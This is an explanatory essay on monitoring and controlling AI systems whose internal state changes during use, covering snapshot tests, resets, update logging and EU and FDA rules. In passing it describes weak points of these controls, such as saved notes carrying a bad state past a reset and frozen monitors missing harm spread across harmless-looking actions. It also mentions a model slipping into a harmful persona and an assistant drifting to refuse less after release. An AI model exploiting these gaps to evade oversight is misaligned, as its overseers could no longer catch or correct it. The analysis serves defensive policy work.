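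Copying the network's state doesn't copy its environment. If the copy can send emails or move a robot arm, testing it in the real environment could do damage, so the operator needs a simulation that matches that environment closely enough for the results to be informative.

Snapshots also raise privacy problems, because each is about as sensitive as the conversation that produced it. Hossain and colleagues' decoder could rebuild much of a short text from a Mamba model's state, and answers to test questions can repeat what a user said in confidence. An operator could automate the tests and release only the scores, but an outside auditor would then struggle to check them. If a user asks the operator to delete some text, every matrix snapshot taken after the model read it may contain traces of it.

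### Deciding when to act

A monitor needs a rule for acting on test results, and the rule has to allow for false alarms. Suppose one state in 10,000 is dangerous, and the tests flag 90 per cent of dangerous states and 1 per cent of harmless ones. A million checks would then flag 90 dangerous states and 9,999 harmless ones. Wiping the state after every flag would destroy the work of about 111 harmless sessions for each dangerous one caught.

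The first response should therefore be easy to carry out and reverse, such as holding back payments and file deletions while the operator repeats the test with different questions. If the second test gives the same result, the saved snapshots can help locate the cause. With 32 snapshots, the operator can find the first bad state in five rounds by testing the middle one and discarding half each time, then check the input log for what the system read just before it. This search assumes that a state stays bad once it has gone bad. In Lampinen and colleagues' script of two arguing models, the probe's margin swung back and forth, so this kind of search could miss the cause.

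The operator can then restore the last good snapshot. But any notes the agent has saved since that snapshot will remain, and loading them could bring the problem back.

#### Resetting on a schedule

Clearing the state at regular intervals avoids the need to detect changes in it. A reset returns the system to the state that testers examined, and anything it then learns can come only from what it has read since. Designers of robot memories already do this for other reasons. The policies in *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) start each episode with a fresh memory, and Tan and colleagues reset theirs before each attempt at a task.

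Resetting the state every 32,000 tokens would limit how much can build up, but not how fast behaviour can change. A few facts were enough to bring out the Hitler persona in Llama 3.3 70B, so the same thing could easily happen between resets.

Resets also erase useful learning. When Tan and colleagues raised or tilted a whiteboard, a policy that adjusted its adapters during the task wiped it successfully in 39 of 40 trials, while a fixed policy succeeded in 34 of 40. Since the adapters reset between attempts, the robot has to adapt again each time. A reset halfway through the drawer task would erase the information about which drawer had been open. Resets may also erase information that made the system safer, such as a user's instruction never to touch a certain folder. An agent could first save such information in notes that a person can read, but the notes may also carry over whatever the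 reset was meant to remove.

### Proposals for models whose weights change

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considered the related problem of a model whose weights keep changing while people use it. Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when testers examine it. After release, users push back on its refusals, most of them for legitimate reasons. The assistant learns that pushback usually comes from honest people and refuses less often, so the test result no longer describes its behavior, even though nobody has attacked it. Chan similarly notes in a conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model.

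The Initiative excludes memory and document retrieval from its argument because an operator can delete a harmful document, while removing a harmful pattern from weights is more like brain surgery. A fast weight matrix falls between these two cases, because an operator can't cut a sentence out of it but can rebuild it from an edited text. The Initiative makes four proposals for changing weights, which it describes as not fully developed, and some apply to a changing state better than others.

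Its *drift bounds* would require a model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined, and to be evaluated again if it moved further. For a state, a bound on the numerical values would be nearly useless, as the two matrices above show. Decay can also remove most of a matrix's old content within a few hundred tokens, so an ordinary conversation would soon exceed the bound. A bound on test results from a snapshot could work. The operator would also state it in tokens instead of months, for example by declaring that tests cover conversations of up to 50,000 tokens.

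*Update logging* carries over best, because each write is small and comes from a single token, whereas a training step can change every weight in a model.

*Compartmentalisation* would separate stable components, which hold the safety behaviour, from components that learn. Systems with fast weights, such as the robot policies in *RoboTTT* (2026), already have a similar structure. But slow and fast weights both contribute to the output, so the separation doesn't protect the safety behaviour. To protect it, an operator would need a component that the changing state can't influence, such as a separate frozen model that checks each action without having seen the conversation. That model could miss harm spread over many actions that look harmless individually.

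Limiting how much of a model can adapt does not necessarily make it perform worse, though. Tan and colleagues' whiteboard policy succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time when it adapted 4 layers and 87.5 per cent when it adapted all 24. Adapting fewer layers also worked better on a plug-insertion task, with 85 per cent success compared with 70. Each figure comes from 20 or 40 trials.

*Continuous certification* would give regulators a live view of how a model behaves. That is conceivable for one model whose weights change for everyone, but a changing state may exist separately in millions of conversations, each with its own private content. A regulator could check a random sample of sessions. If a problem affects one session in 1,000, the sample would need about 3,000 sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case, and the tests would still have to detect it.

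The Initiative also hopes that interpretability could help. If researchers knew the 50 or so internal features that implement refusal, they could check after each update that these had survived. In a system with frozen slow weights, that check would always pass because the mechanism for refusing would still be there. But the mechanism might not activate when the system receives a harmful request in its current state. Finding out would again require running the request on a copy.

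### Does the law count this as learning?

#### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must show in a *conformity assessment* that it meets these requirements. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a later change can make the system count as new and require another assessment. Under Article 3(23), this happens when the change is a *substantial modification*, meaning that the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

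Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. Without this exception, a system that learned from every user could need a new assessment after every conversation.

Neither rule, as CERRE describes them, mentions parameters. The European Commission's text of *Recital 128* describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A recruitment assistant that ranks candidates differently after 500 earlier applications have passed through its context fits that description well. However, the same recital refers to changes in "the algorithm and the performance" of a system, and a provider could argue that the algorithm is unchanged and has only received a longer input. If processing input counted as learning, almost every chat model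 would be a system that continues to learn, and the category would hardly distinguish one system from another.

CERRE's own example is online learning from user interactions or feedback, but it doesn't specify where the system stores what it learns. CERRE also suggests that regulators should consider revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities when they judge whether a system's risks have changed. A system prompt affects only the state, so this is close to learning stored in the state, except that an operator makes the change deliberately. The wording of the articles and the recital is broad enough to cover learning that leaves the parameters fixed, but doesn't explicitly include it. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

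Two duties in the European Commission's text of *Article 15* may matter more in practice. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, whether or not a change in their behaviour is called learning. Systems that continue to learn must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence "input for future operations". Outputs can influence later inputs in this way when an agent reads its own notes, or when a recruitment assistant ranks a candidate with its earlier rankings still in its context. According to *Recital 155*, providers' monitoring after release is also key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

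The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to late 2027 or 2028 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The requirements don't cover a general chat assistant that nobody uses for a high-risk purpose.

#### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that contain AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe its planned changes to a device, how it will develop and validate them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one, though other changes may still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

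According to the National Law Review, the December 2024 version of the guidance lets such a plan cover changes that software makes automatically, also known as "continuous learning". Healthcare Dive reports that manufacturers should state whether changes will be the same on all devices or differ between clinics or individual patients, and that each change should be specific enough to verify and validate.

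A network with fixed parameters could follow one intensive-care patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level for weeks, and adjust its alarms to what is normal for that patient. It would keep everything it learns in its state. This adjustment is automatic and patient-specific, so it resembles the changes that a plan can include. But the manufacturer could argue that the device hasn't been modified, because it already adjusted to patients when the FDA reviewed it. The FDA's summary refers to "modifications to AI-enabled devices" without tying these to parameters, and doesn't settle whether such an adjustment counts.

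Treating the adjustment as a planned change would at least require the manufacturer to validate it. The manufacturer could run the update rule on data recorded from thousands of patients and show that the alarms stayed within safe limits. But it couldn't validate in advance the state that a new patient would produce, so the hospital would still have to check that state during use.
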